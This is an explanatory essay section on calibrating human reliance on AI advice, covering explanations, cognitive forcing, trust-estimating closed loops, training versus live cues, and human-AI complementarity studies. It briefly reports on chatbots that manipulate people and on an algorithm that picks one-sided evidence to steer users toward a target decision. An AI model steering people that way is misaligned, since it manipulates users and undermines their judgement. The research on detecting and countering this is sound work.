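A program can show a confidence score, a source or an explanation beside its answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites research covering five studies and 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the program cites a tax rule, the bookkeeper can look it up in half a minute. If it gives three paragraphs on why a dinner was for business, she still has to study the invoice to judge them, so she may just accept the answer instead. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

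*AI, Take the Wheel* tested explanations and confidence scores in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team answered a question, then saw suggestions from two AI agents and gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Confidence scores were least useful when a team and an AI disagreed, because choosing between their answers by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent proposed carbon with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

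### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's answer. For example, a program can hide its answer until the bookkeeper has entered her own. Ibrahim and colleagues also list smaller obstacles, such as an extra click at a critical point. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three forcing methods failed, particularly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

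Forcing may work better on people who have had some training, because a pause gives the bookkeeper time but no new information. Ten seconds may be enough for her to remember that the program does badly on unusual invoices, but only if she already knows it.

Answering first can also make a mistake harder to correct. In the trivia tournaments, when one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

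### Machines that estimate a person's trust

People who doubt all of an AI's advice need different help from people who accept all of it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested help that varies with the user's trust. Doctors diagnosed patients and lay people answered science questions, 30 problems each, with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

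The researchers then showed people reasons to accept the AI's answer when their trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. However, the system depended on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from what happened in each interaction, but none of their methods accurately identified moments of high and low trust.

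The algorithm in *From Text to Trust* (2025) selects explanations to encourage a target decision. It shows mainly supporting evidence when the target is for people to follow the AI, and mainly contradicting evidence when it is not. For instance, to encourage people to accept a prediction that someone earns over $50,000, it might point out that the person is a man with a professional job. Because the selection is one-sided, if the target decision is wrong, the evidence people see will mostly support the wrong answer.

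Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built a *closed loop*, in which the machine estimates its own capability and the person's trust, displays a message, and takes the person's response into account next time. In their test, a person and an image classifier labelled 50 pictures of things such as ships and dogs. The loop ran once for each picture:

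1. **Capability.** Classifiers usually report the probability they assign to the label they have chosen, which can be high even when the label is wrong. The researchers trained a second neural network on the classifier's internal features to give 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Its output served as the confidence score.
2. **Trust.** Another network predicted the person's trust on a scale from 0 to 100. It used the classifier's recent accuracy and confidence, and whether the person had gone along with its requests. With new participants, its predictions were typically off by about two points.
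3. **Message.** A further network combined the confidence score with the latest trust estimate to predict whether the person would step in. The screen then showed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance".

The person had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture herself. She then saw the classifier's label and confidence, rated her trust, and moved on to the next picture.

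Sixteen engineers and scientists from HRL Laboratories, where the researchers worked, took part, eight in each of two rounds. Only the second round used the full loop. In the first round, the machine requested help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold dropped by five points when the person ignored a request and rose by five when the person stepped in without being asked. Everyone did one session with the trained self-assessment and one with the ordinary probability. The classifier was right 80% of the time in both sessions. The table gives the first-round averages.

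| Measure, per session of 50 pictures | Ordinary probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person stepped in when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Person let a wrong label stand | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with the trained self-assessment in the first round and 52% higher in the second, where team performance and reliance also improved. Both sessions in each round used the same method for deciding when to request help, so the experiment shows the value of better self-assessment, not of estimating trust. Trust was higher even in the first round, where the machine did not use a trust estimate.

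The first-round rule could reinforce a person's mistakes. Suppose the bookkeeper trusts her program too much and ignores four requests in a row. The threshold falls from 50% to 30%, so the program no longer requests help with an invoice when its confidence is 35%. The rule would therefore give the least careful users the fewest warnings. The network that replaced it was trained on how people had behaved in the first round, so it could have had a similar effect. This probably mattered little in the test, because the trained scores were mostly near 0 for wrong labels and near 100% for right ones.

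The participants could also recognise a ship at a glance, and they found out after every picture whether the classifier had been right. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees that a machine will assess itself accurately, especially in unfamiliar situations. They recommend combining self-assessment with offline co-training before and after each task, so that people also learn how much to trust the machine's self-assessment, but they left this for future work.

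### What each approach can know and how it fails

| | Training | Live help |
|---|---|---|
| What it draws on | The machine's past record | The current case, usually as a machine judges it |
| When it acts | Before the work starts and after it ends | Mostly once there is an output to judge |
| Attention it takes | Hours away from the work | Seconds on each case |
| After a change of task or machine | Checking habits may still be useful, but lists of weak spots may not | The vendor can update it, but has to test it again |
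| How it fails | People forget a lesson or apply it to the wrong cases | The cue is wrong, or people stop noticing it |

Whether people are trained beforehand or helped during the task matters most when they hand over work without seeing the result first. In one part of the trivia tournaments, an AI agent could answer on its team's behalf, and a wrong answer could lose points. A team could mute the agent, but it had to decide before seeing the agent's answer, based only on its general expectation of the agent. The researchers estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams, which captured 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have, when the agent might already have lost the team points. The players knew nothing about the agents at the start. A practice round could have shown them some of the agents' weaknesses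 without putting points at risk, whereas a confidence score shown with each answer would have arrived too late to help them decide whether to mute.

Live help can also take more time than it seems to. If the bookkeeper spends ten seconds on a cue for each of the 1,200 invoices she handles between updates, the total is 200 minutes, slightly more than the three-hour course in the last section's example. Showing warnings only on doubtful answers would save time, but most of the warnings could be false alarms. Suppose the program gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and a warning appears on 40 of those and on 95 of the 950 it gets right. She sees 135 warnings, and 70% are false alarms. *Who Does What?* mentions the resulting "alert fatigue" among physicians. Warmsley and colleagues describe a method by Fukuchi and Yamada that reduces the number of cues by predicting how a person will behave with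 and without each one.

Skills learned in training may last longer than the benefit of a cue. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026), which is about search engines, contrasts *nudging*, which steers people's choices through the design of what they see, with *boosting*, which strengthens their own abilities. People can apply a skill, such as comparing sources, in new settings, but boosting takes more effort and depends on their motivation and prior knowledge. If the bookkeeper relies on a coloured flag, she loses that help when her firm buys a program without one.

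The benefit of combining training with help during the task depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose a lesson fails to alert a user to 30% of the program's errors, and a cue during the task also fails for 30%. Both fail for only 9% of errors if the misses are independent, but for 30% if they miss the same ones. Training is therefore most useful alongside a confidence score when it covers errors the program makes with high confidence, because the score doesn't flag them.

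### Experiments that combine the two

James Walliser, Ewart de Visser and Tyler Shaw studied *system-wide trust*, the tendency to judge every machine in a group by its worst member, in people supervising several drones. Shaw (2022) reports in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* that 161 students supervised four simulated drones in the first experiment. Software labelled each target as an enemy or a friend, and participants could either accept the label or look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Some participants had three drones whose labels were always right and one whose labels were right 70% of the time, while the others had four whose labels were always right. In both groups, some participants learned the drones' accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, while others got neither.

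If the drones had equal numbers of targets, someone who accepted every label from the mixed group would be right 92.5% of the time. She could catch every error by checking only the faulty drone's photographs, a quarter of the total. Participants without the information checked all four drones about equally often. Those with it checked the faulty drone more than the others and were slightly more accurate overall. But they still checked the three perfect drones more often than informed participants who had no faulty drone, so knowing the exact figures did not remove system-wide trust.

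The team also tested scenario-based training, and de Visser and colleagues report that participants who had both this training and the performance information had the best checking rates and response times. Their summary gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. The performance information was also partly instruction, at least in the first experiment, because participants received the accuracy figures before they started.

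Experienced operators may need less help with this problem. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which pilots seemed able to maintain specific trust in the reliable drones. Giving the drones different names and suggested capabilities did not significantly change the pilots' trust. Practice can still improve how well experienced people check targets. In an experiment with 40 military aircrew, a 45-minute session of repeated target checks significantly reduced errors and response times.

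Qazi's group tested what live help adds for people who have already had general training. Their June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without nudges. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. The nudges told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. They also gave an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for its advice on each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

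Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group that received nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The research team's first trial had shown that AI-trained physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice, and this one shows that live help can improve their performance.

The trial tested the two parts of the nudge together, but the traffic light probably helped more, since people in Behzad and colleagues' experiment gained little from knowing a model's overall accuracy. The trial's researchers had planted the errors, though, which may have made them easier for the other three models to spot. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on natural errors before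 relying on it.

In the IntegrAI experiments, people who had the lessons did no better when they also saw live recommendations. To separate the effects of training and live help, researchers would need to compare four groups (training only, live help only, both, and neither) and include some cases in which the live help is wrong.

### When people can't do the task or check the answer

Training and cues can help the bookkeeper choose between her own answer and the program's, but this is useful only if one of them is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this limit applies. More than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered questions that tested their knowledge and their ability to find facts, read long texts and detect deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9%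 of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

Software then chose between the two answers based on how confident the model and the workers were. It scored 69.3%, 0.4 points better than the model alone, but the study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. The workers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect chooser would have scored about 78%, with both wrong on the remaining questions. The software captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain. The model's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, and on the deception questions it did no better than chance.

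The researchers also tried helping workers directly on questions where the model's confidence was low, by showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 such questions, the workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Workers mostly learned the model's right answers rather than how to catch its errors. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model had been right, but by only 5.3 points where it had been wrong, which could be chance. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

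In another condition, the model split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 41.7 points on a set of very hard science questions, and didn't change on deception. In the deception task, the model had split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Help during the task can therefore direct people's attention away from what they need to check.

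Deception was also where people had the most to contribute. On one set of deception questions, workers scored slightly higher than the model (83.3% against 81.7%). They noticed attempts to manipulate people, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. Training could teach people to look for the kind of deception the model tends to miss, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. They also note that their participants were not experts, and that experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes on difficult science.

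Someone who can neither do the task nor check the answer can still ask for help. Suppose an invoice depends on a foreign tax treaty that the bookkeeper has never read. The program is right on 60% of such invoices, and she would be right on 30%. However well she knows the program's weaknesses, she can't improve on its answer, but she can send the invoice to a specialist who is right 95% of the time and takes an hour. Consulting the specialist saves time on average if an error would waste more than about three hours. If she wrongly believed that the program was right on 90% of these invoices, she would consult the specialist only when an error would waste more than 20 hours.
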